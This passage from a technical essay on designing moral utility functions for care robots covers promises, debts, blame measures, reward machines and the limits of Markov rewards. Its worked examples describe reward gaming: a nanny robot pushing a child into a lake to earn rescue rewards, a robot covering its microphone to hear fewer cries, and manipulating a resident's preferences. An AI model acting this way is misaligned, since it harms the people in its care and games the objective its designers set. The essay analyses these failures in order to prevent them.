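Here $|h|$ is the number of steps in $h$, $t$ is the step from which the agent is looking ahead, $w$ is a weight that usually shrinks for later steps, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after doing $a$ given the history $h$. The history includes the agent's own actions, so a utility function over histories can assign different scores to the robot dropping a cup and the cup falling by itself.

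Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) defined utility more narrowly, as the sum of the credits an agent will receive in future. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaced the sum with any continuous function of the whole history. "Continuous" means roughly that two histories which agree for long enough have almost the same utility. Without this condition there may be no best plan. In the paper's example, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward is $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$. The agent should collect it eventually, but it always does better to wait one more step. The paper also showed that once an agent has observed a past, it only needs to compare the continuations of that past.

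A robot's record contains only its actions and sensor readings, but a moral utility function scores what happened to people. Hibbard's agent therefore infers a model of its environment from the record, then averages the utility over all the sequences of hidden states that the model allows, weighted by their probabilities. He designed it this way to stop agents from deluding themselves. If a care robot scored higher when it heard fewer cries for help, for example, it could raise its score by covering its microphone.

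The history must also include the time after the robot stops working. In the usual theory, an agent that ceases to exist collects no more reward. But Ada's life goes on after the robot's battery fails, so a function that scores benefits and costs to her must include what happens to her afterward.

### When the past drops out

Suppose the utility of a history is a score for the past plus a score for the future, $U(h,f) = G(h) + F(f)$. Then for any two actions $a$ and $b$,

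$$EU(a \mid h) - EU(b \mid h) = \big(G(h) + E[F \mid h,a]\big) - \big(G(h) + E[F \mid h,b]\big)$$

$$= E[F \mid h,a] - E[F \mid h,b]$$

When the robot compares possible futures, the score for the past cancels, however large it is. It also doesn't matter if the past multiplies every future score by the same positive number. The past affects what the robot should value only when it changes how one future compares with another.

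The past can still matter as evidence. If Ada has fallen twice this week, she is more likely to fall again, which changes $P(f \mid h,a)$ even when $U$ is additive. A robot with an additive utility function therefore still needs a memory, but only to make predictions.

Several planners in machine ethics use utility functions that ignore the past. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) represents act utilitarianism by summing the utility gained or lost in each step from one state to the next. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses a consequentialist test that judges a plan by the total value of the facts that are true in the final state. These choices keep the calculation simple and are probably harmless for many household tasks. A designer can also include a fact about the past in the description of the present, such as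 a note that the robot owes Clara a box of tea. But the utility function then still depends on what happened earlier, and somebody had to realise that the fact was worth including.

### Promises, debts, burdens and dangers

Suppose the care robot promised Ada yesterday that it would read to her at four o'clock, and at four Ben would like company too. Reading to Ada is worth 5 and sitting with Ben is worth 8. If the promise takes 6 off every future in which the robot doesn't read to Ada, sitting with Ben is worth only 2, so the robot should keep its promise. Without the promise, it should sit with Ben.

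If Ada remembers that the robot promised to visit, a utilitarian can account for the promise without scoring histories, because her disappointment is a future harm that any decent forecast would include. But people in care homes often forget, and if Ada has forgotten, a robot that scores only future welfare will go to Ben. Those who think promises matter only because of the expectations they create should accept this result, but anyone who thinks the robot still owes Ada the visit needs a function over histories.

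Debts raise a similar problem. Say the robot used Clara's last box of tea for Ben's visitors and now has one new box to give away. If Ben would enjoy it slightly more than Clara, a robot that maximizes an additive function will give it to Ben, even though it owes Clara a box.

The objection to looking only at the future also applies to burdens, even when no one has a special obligation. Suppose two residents, Ada and Ben, call at the same time each night and one has to wait. If every wait adds 1 to the total burden, it makes no difference who waits, and the robot could pick Ada every night for a month. Suppose instead that $n$ waits by the same person add up to a burden of $n^2$. If Ada has already waited three times and Ben has never waited, another wait adds 7 for Ada but only 1 for Ben, so Ben should wait. The comparison between the two futures then depends on who has waited before.

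In *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argued that fairness over time often depends on the whole sequence of states and actions. They compared two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in the last two. In the other, each country gets 10,000 a month. Both plans end with 40,000 doses each, so a score based only on the final totals rates them equally. A designer could instead score each month by the smaller of the two running totals and add the results. In thousands of doses, the first plan then gets $0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60$ and the second gets $10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100$. Alamdari and colleagues call this kind of repeated check "periodic fairness". However, *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*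 (2025) points out that a perfect memory of past allocations makes the number of states grow without limit.

People's past preferences can matter as well. A robot that scores Ada's satisfaction at each moment could persuade her that she never liked walking, then keep her contentedly in her chair. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposed a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. The robot would then have to judge Ada's present life as she would have judged it before they talked. This would block the manipulation but also make the robot slow to respect a genuine change of mind.

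Finally, the robot may have created the danger itself. If Clara slips on a floor that the robot has just mopped while Ben trips over his own rug, and both are equally hurt, many people would say that the robot should go to Clara first, but an additive function would give the same score to helping either one first.

### The robot that pushes a child into a lake

Rewarding a robot for helping people can give it a reason to put them in danger. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that pushes a child into a lake so it can rescue her. In their model, "baby rescued" has a utility of 0.5 and "baby in the water" has −0.2. Going home after a rescue also scores 0.5, and going home while the baby is still in the water scores −0.3.

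If the robot adds up the scores of the worlds it passes through, rescuing the baby from the water is worth $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$. Pushing her back in and rescuing her again adds another 0.3, and so does every further round. Giving less weight to later scores doesn't help much. If each step counts for $\gamma$ times the one before, another round is worth $-0.2\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2$, which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.4.

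Yun and colleagues looked for an aggregation function, a rule that turns a sequence of worlds into one score, that would not reward the cycle. For a sequence $S = [w_0, \dots, w_n]$ they considered three:

$$\sigma_{mean}(S) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} u(w_i)$$

$$\sigma_{blame}(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\min(0, u(w_i))}{|K|}$$

$$\sigma_{occ}(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\min(0, u(w_i))}{|K| \times occ_i}$$

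Here $|K|$ is the number of bad worlds in the sequence, and $occ_i$ is how many times the sequence has visited world $w_i$ by step $i$. If there are no bad worlds, the blame and occurrence functions give 0. Both start counting at $w_1$, so the robot is not held responsible for the situation it starts in. The functions give the published figures only if $|K|$ counts every visit to a bad world, including repeat visits and the starting world.

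| Sequence | Sum | Mean | Blame | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Water, go home | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Water, rescued | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Water, rescued, water | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Water, rescued, water, rescued | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the mean is $(−0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.15$. The blame function leaves out the first −0.2 and divides the second by two, because the baby has been in the water twice. The occurrence function divides by two again, because this is the second visit to the same world.

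The mean is 0.15 both for a single rescue and for a rescue followed by a push and another rescue. The robot no longer gains by pushing the baby in, but it loses nothing by doing so. The blame and occurrence functions rank the single rescue higher.

Yun and colleagues also listed nine properties that a good aggregation function might have, and these are their verdicts on six of them.

| Property | What it requires | Mean | Blame | Occurrence |
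|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | Adding worlds never raises the score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss conservation | If adding a sequence lowers the score, that sequence alone scores zero or less | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redundancy | Repeating a sequence has less effect each time | No | No | Yes |
| Increasing losses | Each further loss counts for more | No | No | No |
| Zero initialisation | A single world scores zero | No | Yes | Yes |
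| Value initialisation | A single world scores its own utility | Yes | No | No |

No function could have all of these properties, because a single world can't score both zero and its own utility unless that utility is zero. The mean fails loss conservation because it falls whenever the robot adds something good but below average. For example, a baby who is already safe scores 0.5, and adding "water, rescued" lowers the mean to 0.27, even though that pair has a positive score of 0.15 by itself.

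Non-recovery matters most for the lake, because this property is supposed to stop a robot from making up for a bad act later. The paper attributes it to the blame and occurrence functions, but their formulas don't have it. Suppose a good start leads to a world worth −0.5 and then to one worth −0.1. The score is −0.5 after the first bad world and $(-0.5 - 0.1)/2 = -0.3$ after the second, because the formulas average over the bad worlds. A robot that has already done a large harm can therefore improve its score by doing a small one.

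The occurrence function has this problem in the lake case itself. Its score is about −0.056 after two pushes, −0.054 after three, and −0.037 after ten, which is better than the −0.05 for one push. A robot that had never pushed the baby would still have the best score, but one that had pushed twice could raise its score by pushing again. Leaving out the division by $|K|$ in the blame function would fix this, but scores could then fall below −1, which Yun and colleagues did not allow.

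Both functions also give no reward for benefits. Rescuing the baby from the water at the start scores 0, and so does a day spent in a cupboard where nothing bad happens. The robot prefers the rescue to going home without her, because leaving her is another bad world. But it has no reason to read to Ada or bring her tea, so neither function could serve as a complete moral utility function.

### A push and an accidental fall

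All three functions depend only on the sequence of worlds. Suppose a baby who is safe on the shore ends up in the water and the robot gets her out. The blame and occurrence functions give −0.2 whether the robot pushed her or she slipped. The underlying model can't distinguish the two cases either, because it labels each step between two worlds with a single action, merging all the actions that could produce that step. If the baby could get wet because the robot pushed her or because it let her play at the edge, the model represents the robot as having done both.

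A score that covers only single moments may be enough to keep a robot from pushing a child into water for no reason, because the robot loses points whenever a child gets wet, whatever the cause. The cause matters when the robot must choose between harms. If pushing one child in would stop two others from slipping in, a robot that only counts wet children will push. It will also score saving a child it pushed the same as saving one who fell.

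A designer could add "the robot pushed her" to the description of the world and give that fact a low utility. The planner in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles* can do something similar by attaching moral values to actions as well as facts. But a fixed penalty on pushes would sometimes be wrong, because pushing a child into shallow water is the right thing to do if a branch is about to fall on her.

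### Scoring the child's welfare instead of the rescue

The lake case also depends on an odd choice of what to score. The robot gets 0.5 only for rescuing the child, even though a child who has just been rescued is no better off than one who never fell in. Suppose the designer instead scores the child's condition at every moment, giving 0.5 when she is dry and −0.2 when she is in the water, whatever the robot does. Over two steps, leaving a dry child alone scores $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, while pushing her in and pulling her out scores $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$, so pushing her in lowers the total by 0.7.

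This function adds up scores for single moments, so the past doesn't affect the robot's choice, yet it still removes the robot's reason to push. The lake case is therefore good evidence against rewarding robots for rescues, but much weaker evidence that a utility function has to depend on the past.

Designers sometimes want to reward improvement anyway, because a robot learns faster if it gets feedback along the way. Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, lets them do this without creating profitable cycles. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the child's welfare in state $s$, and pays the robot $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the payments over $T$ steps add up to

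$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because everything in between cancels. A push costs 0.7, the rescue returns 0.7, and the round trip earns nothing. With discounting, the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term fades away as $T$ grows, and the second was fixed before the robot acted. Adding these payments to an existing reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged.

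Shaping was designed to supplement a reward that is already correct. If the shaping rewards were the robot's only reward and it didn't discount future rewards, pushing the child in and then rescuing them would score the same as doing nothing, as it did under the mean. The designer would still need to penalize the time the child spends in the water.

Scoring welfare moment by moment is the better fix for the lake example, but it ignores responsibility. Such a robot would push one child in to keep two others from falling in, and it would choose at random between rescuing the child it had pushed and the child who had slipped. A consequentialist may say that this is correct, and that people talk about responsibility mainly because blame encourages them to behave well. Anyone who disagrees has to include the robot's own part in events in $U$.

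### Degrees of blame

Joseph Halpern, who also worked on the causal definition of harm, offered a way to measure that part with Max Kleiman-Weiner. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with how much more likely action $a$ makes a bad outcome $\varphi$ than an alternative $a'$ would:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\; P(\varphi \mid a) - P(\varphi \mid a')\big)$$

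They then reduce the blame if the alternative was costly. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but people don't usually blame him for not doing so. With $c(a)$ for the expected cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness is

$$db_N(a,\varphi) = \max_{a'} \; \delta_{a,a',\varphi}\,\frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$$

where $N$ is larger than the cost of any available action. A larger $N$ means that cost excuses less.

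Suppose the robot is beside the lake with a child. If it pushes her, she certainly gets wet. If it stands by, she slips in with probability 0.02. If it holds her hand, she stays dry, but this costs 5 because the robot neglects other work. Let $N$ be 10. Pushing has a blameworthiness of 0.98, because standing by would have cost nothing and almost certainly kept her dry. Standing by has a blameworthiness of $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$. If she ends up in the water, the robot's score can now depend on how she got there.

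The result depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had. An investigator can apply that standard to a robot after an accident, but the robot can only use the model it was given when it chooses what to do. If the people who built that model were careless about lakes, the robot will calculate that it is blameless.

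One way to use the measure is to subtract $\kappa$ times the robot's blameworthiness from the utility of a history. The robot then prefers to stand by if $\kappa$ is above about 0.3, even with the original scores, where each push and rescue gains 0.3. But blame for a past push lowers the utility of every later option equally, so it doesn't affect which one the robot chooses. The penalty can therefore deter further pushes, but it gives the robot no reason to make up for a push that has already happened.

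If the robot is to help the child it pushed before the child who slipped, its blame for the push must affect how it scores possible futures. The designer could give extra weight to the pushed child's losses. The extra weight must apply only to her losses. If it applied to all of her welfare, every good day she had later would also count for more, and the robot could raise its score by pushing her in.

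The measure treats acts and omissions alike, which may surprise people who want it to restrain the robot. In the standard trolley problem, a man is fully blameworthy for one death if he pulls the lever and for each of five deaths if he does nothing. If the robot adds up its blame, it gets 1 for pulling the lever and 5 for doing nothing, so it pulls the lever, just as it would by counting deaths. By the same reasoning, it would push one child in to save two others from slipping in.

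The designer could compare each action only with a default, such as doing nothing. Then the robot would be to blame for the child it pushed but not for the two it failed to save. It would also be blameless if it watched a child drown, unless the default were to rescue her. The designer would therefore still face the problem of choosing a baseline.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do use a default for praise, because it would be strange to praise Bob for not shooting Tom. But if the robot earns praise one step at a time, the lake problem returns. After pushing a child in, the robot can earn praise for pulling her out, since that is much better than letting her drown. Over the whole plan, she is no safer than if the robot had left her alone. The robot therefore has to set the default before the push, which it can only do if it scores the whole sequence.

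Intention is separate from blame. On a simplified version of their definition, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to act as it did were that outcome going to happen anyway. The nanny robot intends the child to be in the water, because it would not need to push her if she were going in anyway. A robot that knocks her in while running to a fire does not intend it, because it would have taken the same path even if she were going in anyway. The measure of blame gives both robots a high score if they could easily have avoided knocking her in, so a designer who thinks motive matters has to add it separately.

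Blame also becomes harder to assign when several agents are involved. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's fishing example, each fisherman may reasonably believe that the others will take too many fish whatever he does. His restraint would then make little difference, so his blameworthiness is low, and the fishermen's individual blame can add up to much less than the blame of the group. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, which is almost fully blameworthy, and then dividing the blame using ideas from Chockler and Halpern's earlier *Responsibility and blame*, but they leave the details open. A care home with three robots would have the same problem if each robot expected the other two to ignore Ada's call.

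Someone also has to supply the probabilities and utilities. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) implements the definitions with models learned from data, and can infer the utilities by assuming that people are more likely to make decisions with higher expected utility. That assumption is reasonable for careful people, but if the data came from tired staff who left the quieter residents until last, the robot would learn that quiet residents matter less and would assign little blame for making them wait.

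## Storing the relevant past without storing everything

Most planning methods for robots work only if the past makes no difference to the score. The Utilibot's planner, for example, relies on the *Markov property*, the defining condition of a Markov decision process, under which only the present state and action matter. This property allows the planner to give each state a single value and to work out those values from one another:

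$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the best expected total from state $s$ onwards, $R$ is the reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

A promise breaks the condition because the care home may look the same with or without it. In the earlier example, reading to Ada at four o'clock is worth 5 and sitting with Ben is worth 8, or 2 if the robot promised yesterday to read. A planner with one value per state must pick the same action whether or not the robot promised. If the robot has promised on a fraction $q$ of days, sitting with Ben is worth $8 - 6q$ on average. The robot will therefore read to Ada every day if $q$ is above one half. If $q$ is below one half, it will sit with Ben every day and break every promise. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes the same failure in a robot that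 should make coffee on request. The robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how costly coffee is.

Choosing each action based on the complete history would solve this, but there are far too many possible histories. A robot with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step has 100 possible histories after one step and a trillion after six.

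### Adding a memory to the state

The usual repair keeps only the part of the past that affects the score:

1. List the facts about the past that change how one future compares with another, such as "the robot has an unkept promise to Ada".
2. Give the robot a memory $m$ with one value for each combination of those facts.
3. Write an update rule, $m' = \delta(m, s, a, s')$, that fixes how each step changes the memory.
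4. Treat the pair $(s, m)$ as the state, and attach the rewards to steps between pairs.

The memory updates deterministically, so the probability of moving from $(s,m)$ to $(s',m')$ is $P(s' \mid s,a)$ if the update rule gives $m'$, and 0 otherwise. Because the next pair depends only on the present pair and the action, the ordinary planner works unchanged. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) proved in *Rewarding Behaviors* that the best policy for the enlarged problem is also best for the original one, as long as the two have the same transition probabilities and give the same rewards along matching histories.

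A planner of this kind collects its score step by step, while a moral utility function scores the whole history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how to convert one into the other. After a history $h$, the reward for the next step $t$ is the change it makes to the utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

As in reward shaping, the intermediate terms cancel when these rewards are added up, leaving the utility of the whole history. In general the robot needs the complete history to compute the rewards, so a smaller memory is enough only if it still determines each change in utility. Two pasts can share a memory value if replacing one with the other shifts the score of every future by the same amount, because a constant shift doesn't affect any choice.

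### Writing the rewards in temporal logic

Bacchus and colleagues wrote that finding a small memory by hand takes "considerable cleverness". They proposed that the designer instead specify which behaviour to reward, in a logic that can refer to the past, and let an algorithm find the memory. Their logic adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not": previously ($\ominus$), once ($\Diamond$, meaning at some time up to now), always, and since ($\mathsf{S}$).

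Let $C$ mean "the robot promises to read" and $G$ mean "the robot reads". The formula $G \wedge \Diamond C$ rewards every reading that follows a promise, so a single promise would go on earning rewards for years. A better version is

$$G \wedge \ominus(\neg G \;\mathsf{S}\; C)$$

which is true when the robot is reading now and, up to the previous step, had not read since it promised. It rewards only the first reading. The designer can also reward promptness by adding formulas with deadlines of one, two and three steps, worth $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Reading after one step then earns $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$, after two steps $r_2 + r_3$, and after three steps $r_3$.

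To build the memory, the algorithm works backwards from each formula to what must have been true one step earlier. For example, "Ada has fallen at some time" is true now if she is falling now or if it was already true one step ago, so the algorithm needs to store only one yes-or-no fact for it, however long the history.

The algorithm can also drop facts that no longer matter. Suppose the robot earns a reward for helping a resident who was in pain two steps ago. There are four current states, since the robot is either helping or not and the resident is either in pain or not. Recording whether the resident was in pain at each of the previous two steps would raise the number to 16, but only 12 are necessary, because the pain of two steps ago can't affect any reward when the robot isn't helping.

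Some rewards need a large memory. If $L$ is the total length of the formulas, each original state may split into as many as $2^L$ states. With hourly steps, "Ada took a tablet exactly eight hours ago" requires a separate record for each hour, which makes $2^8 = 256$ combinations. "Ada took a tablet within the last eight hours" requires only the time since her last tablet, or about ten values, and is more useful for preventing a double dose. The wording of the rules can therefore affect the number of states more than the number of rules does. Later work adapted the translation to particular planners. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), for instance, describes a version designed for anytime search, which can return a usable plan whenever someone interrupts it.

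### A machine for one promise

A *reward machine* represents the memory as a small diagram. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of memory states with a starting state, a rule for moving between states, and a rule for the reward. A separate labelling function turns each step in the world into a set of events, such as "the robot has picked up the coffee", and the machine changes state according to those events. In the paper's main example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to its second state, delivering the coffee earns the reward, and breaking a decoration on the way ends the task with no reward.

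A machine for the promise to Ada needs three memory states. Any event not in this table leaves the memory unchanged and scores 0.

| Memory | Event | New memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | The robot promises to read at four | Promise open | 0 |
| Promise open | The robot reads to Ada | No promise | 0 |
| Promise open | Ada says she would rather sleep | No promise | 0 |
| Promise open | Four o'clock passes without a reading | Promise broken | −6 |
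| Promise broken | The robot makes amends | No promise | 2 |

The planner adds these scores to the welfare that each action produces. With no promise, the robot sits with Ben, for a total of 8. With a promise open, it reads to Ada, which totals 5, because sitting with Ben and then making amends would total only $8 - 6 + 2 = 4$. The "promise broken" state also gives the robot a reason to put things right afterwards, which a penalty for past blame cannot do.

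The reward for making amends must be set carefully. If amends earn more than 3 and take no time, the robot will sit with Ben, break its promise to Ada and apologise. If they earn more than 6, it could gain by making promises in order to break them, as the nanny robot gains from the lake.

A reward machine has only finitely many memory states, so it can follow sequences, loops and conditions but cannot count without limit. It therefore cannot track a burden that grows as the square of the number of times someone has waited, unless the designer caps the count or resets it every month. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* proposes a memory in which older events count for less. If each past wait loses a tenth of its weight every night, one person's total never exceeds 10, however long the robot runs. To use an exact planner, the designer still has to round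 the total to one of a finite number of values. A wait also loses nine-tenths of its weight after 22 nights, which seems reasonable for a missed cup of tea but not for a serious injury or a promise with a distant date.

### The count for five residents

A memory of $k$ independent yes-or-no facts has $2^k$ values, and it multiplies the number of states by that amount. Suppose the care robot looks after five residents, each of whom is asleep, content, calling or hurt, and can itself be in any of five rooms. That makes $4^5 \times 5 = 5120$ states. Now add two facts about each resident: whether the robot has an open promise to them, and whether they had to wait the last time they called. Ten facts have $2^{10} = 1024$ combinations, so there are

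$$5120 \times 1024 = 5{,}242{,}880$$

states. A complete table of transition probabilities for one action grows from 26 million entries to about 27 trillion, although nearly all of them are zero. A third fact about each resident would bring the number of states to 168 million.

This is still much smaller than the history itself, because a record of just the last three states would have 134 billion possible values. The designer can also shrink the memory by limiting which facts can be true together. If the robot may have only one promise open at a time, the five promise facts have 6 combinations instead of 32. If it records only who waited most recently, the five waiting facts also shrink to 6 (five names or nobody). The memory then has 36 values instead of 1024, and the number of states falls to 184,320. But the robot must then refuse Ben a promise while it owes one to Ada, and it keeps no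 record of any wait but the last.

A robot that learns by trial and error can also learn about every memory state from one walk to Ada's room, because the memory affects the score but not the layout of the building. After each real step, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues works out what the reward and the next memory state would have been from every other memory state, and trains on all the results. They proved that this still leads to the best policy when the robot keeps a separate value for each state and action and tries each combination often enough. With 1024 memory states, each real step produces 1024 training examples, so the method reduces the amount of real experience needed more than it reduces computation. Alamdari and colleagues also generate extra training data in FairOCM, their algorithm for learning fair policies.

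### What rewards on single states cannot express

Some tasks can't be expressed through rewards that ignore the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who can specify a task for a learning agent as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no reward on single steps can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where always going north or always going east is acceptable but mixing them is not.

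Equal treatment is a moral example with the same structure. Suppose the robot visits Ada and then Ben every evening, and each visit can be long or short. The home accepts two long visits or two short ones, but not one of each. Let $a_L$ and $a_S$ be the rewards for a long and a short visit to Ada, and $b_L$ and $b_S$ the rewards for Ben. Then

$$(a_L + b_L) + (a_S + b_S) = (a_L + b_S) + (a_S + b_L)$$

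whatever the numbers are. The two equal policies have the same total as the two unequal ones, so they can't both score higher than both of the others. One bit of memory solves the problem. If the robot arrives at Ben's door knowing whether Ada had a long visit, the designer can reward a match.

The theorem assumes a finite environment and deterministic policies that depend only on the present state. It also assumes that the discount factor is part of the environment and that Alice compares policies by their value from the starting state. Under these assumptions, tasks that no reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became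 more different from each other.

They also found a method that produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A designer could use it to check whether a moral rule needs memory before adding any. The result holds for a known environment, though. Even if a task can be expressed as a reward in each of two care homes, there may be no single reward that works in both.

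If the task is to follow a single memoryless policy, there is always a reward function that makes that policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by assigning a reward of 1 to the action the policy chooses and −1 to any other. But a designer who already knew the right action in every state would not need a utility function.

Bowling and colleagues approached the question from the other side and asked which preferences a sum of rewards can represent exactly. They begin with preferences over gambles whose results are whole histories. The first four conditions are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern: completeness (any two gambles are comparable), transitivity (no cycles), independence (mixing both options with the same third one doesn't change their order) and continuity (some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one).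 The fifth condition is new. If the same step $t$ comes before two histories $A$ and $B$, it can only scale the difference between them:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

They proved that all five conditions hold if and only if each step $t$ has a reward $r(t)$ such that $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$.

The promise fails the fifth condition. Let $t$ be the promise, $A$ reading to Ada and $B$ sitting with Ben. The score for $A$ minus the score for $B$ is $5 - 8 = -3$ without the promise and $5 - 2 = 3$ with it, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be −1. Adding "promise open" to the state fixes this, because sitting with Ben while owing Ada a visit then counts as a different step from sitting with him when no visit is owed. The natural choice for a moral score is $\gamma(t) = 1$ throughout, which gives later welfare its full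 weight.

Memory does not fix violations of the first four conditions. A rule that gives strict priority to avoiding grave harms violates continuity, because it allows no chance of a grave harm, however small, in exchange for a cup of tea. A limit on risk violates independence. Suppose the robot must maximise welfare while keeping the chance of a fall at or below 5 per cent. Plan A has a 4 per cent chance of a fall and welfare 3, and plan B has 6 per cent and welfare 10, so the robot must choose A. Now let a coin toss decide whether the robot carries out its plan or does nothing, which has no risk and no benefit. This halves the figures to 2 per cent and 1.5 for A, and 3 per cent and 5 for B. Both are now within the limit, so the robot prefers B, although the plans themselves have not changed. A planner can still obey such a limit, but it is then not simply maximising a moral utility function.

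Completeness is the condition that moral philosophers are most likely to reject. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that using a single reward rules out goals that can't be compared. If Ada's safety and independence can't be compared, no way of scoring each history with a single number is correct. The robot must still do something when she tries to stand, and its choice will favour one or the other, but that doesn't show that one choice is better. A designer who thinks there is no fact about which is better might prefer the robot to ask Ada.

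Preferences about what the robot *would* do in situations that never arise also can't be expressed by any score over actual histories. If two robots behave identically, except that one would ignore a cry for help that never comes, Bowling and colleagues treat them as equally good because they produce the same histories. Someone who cares about a robot's character as well as its effects will disagree.

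### When the robot did not see what happened

All of these methods assume that the robot's memory is correct. The robot can log its own promises reliably, but not promises that a nurse made on its behalf or accidents that happened while it was charging. Sensors also can't detect some of the events. To set a yes-or-no label such as "the robot caused this injury" in a reward machine, the labelling function has to work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

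Suppose the robot returns from charging to find Clara on the kitchen floor and Ben on his rug. Ben is hurt a little worse, so helping him first is worth 8 and helping Clara first is worth 6. If Clara slipped because the robot left the floor wet, the robot's responsibility raises the value of helping her first to 11. If the probability that the robot was responsible is $p$, helping Clara first is worth $6 + 5p$, so the robot should go to her whenever $p$ is above 0.4. Suppose $p$ is 0.45. If the robot stored only the more likely answer, it would record "not responsible" and go to Ben first, even though helping Clara first is worth 8.25 and helping Ben first is worth 8.

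The robot therefore has to store probabilities instead of facts. Ten known yes-or-no facts take ten bits, but ten uncertain ones that may depend on each other take up to 1023 probabilities, and planning with them is much harder. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes how to run a reward machine on observations when the robot can't see the full state. In that setting, the Markov property holds again if the robot also knows the machine's true state, but the robot in the kitchen doesn't know it.

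Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where the designer, who supplies the rewards, observes more than the robot. Staff who have watched the kitchen camera could score the robot's decision correctly during training, but on a later evening the robot would still have to guess without the footage.

### Learning the machine or writing it with a language model

Researchers have recently tried to spare designers from drawing reward machines by hand. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, to turn a plain-language task description into a reward machine. The machine then rewards a learning agent for partial progress, such as collecting a key or opening a door. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) also uses reward machines to specify tasks. In its running example, an agent must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a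 triangle. *RM-VLM* (2026) extends the approach to reward machines whose events come from images.

In examples like these, a camera can detect each event. "The robot broke its promise" is much harder to recognise, and a generated machine might well omit the row in which Ada releases the robot from its promise. But a nurse can read a five-row table and notice what is missing, which she can't do with the weights of a neural network. So reward machines are a sensible format for moral rules that a language model has drafted, provided that someone reads them.

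Other researchers infer the machine from experience. This is difficult when the rewards are noisy, as people's moral ratings would be. If one nurse scores a broken promise at −5 and another at −7, either no ordinary reward machine fits both scores or the learned machine becomes very large by fitting the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses this by letting the machine's rewards be random. When the robot can observe only part of its situation, the smallest machine that fits is not always the best one, according to *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025). One reason is that memory can also help with prediction. A machine that stores only what affects the score might leave out Ada's two falls this week, which the robot needs to estimate the chance of a third.

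*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) assumes even less and tries to recover a machine from behaviour without seeing the rewards, the memory states or the events. Many machines can explain the same behaviour, and the paper calls the one with the fewest memory states minimal. For a moral score, the size of the rewards matters at least as much as the number of memory states. If a nurse always reads to Ada after promising to, even though sitting with Ben would do 3 points more good, any penalty above 3 for breaking the promise explains her behaviour. A robot that learned a penalty of 4 and one that learned 400 would act the same on ordinary afternoons, but only the first would break its promise if Ben were in severe pain.

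## Predicting results and choosing an action in working robots

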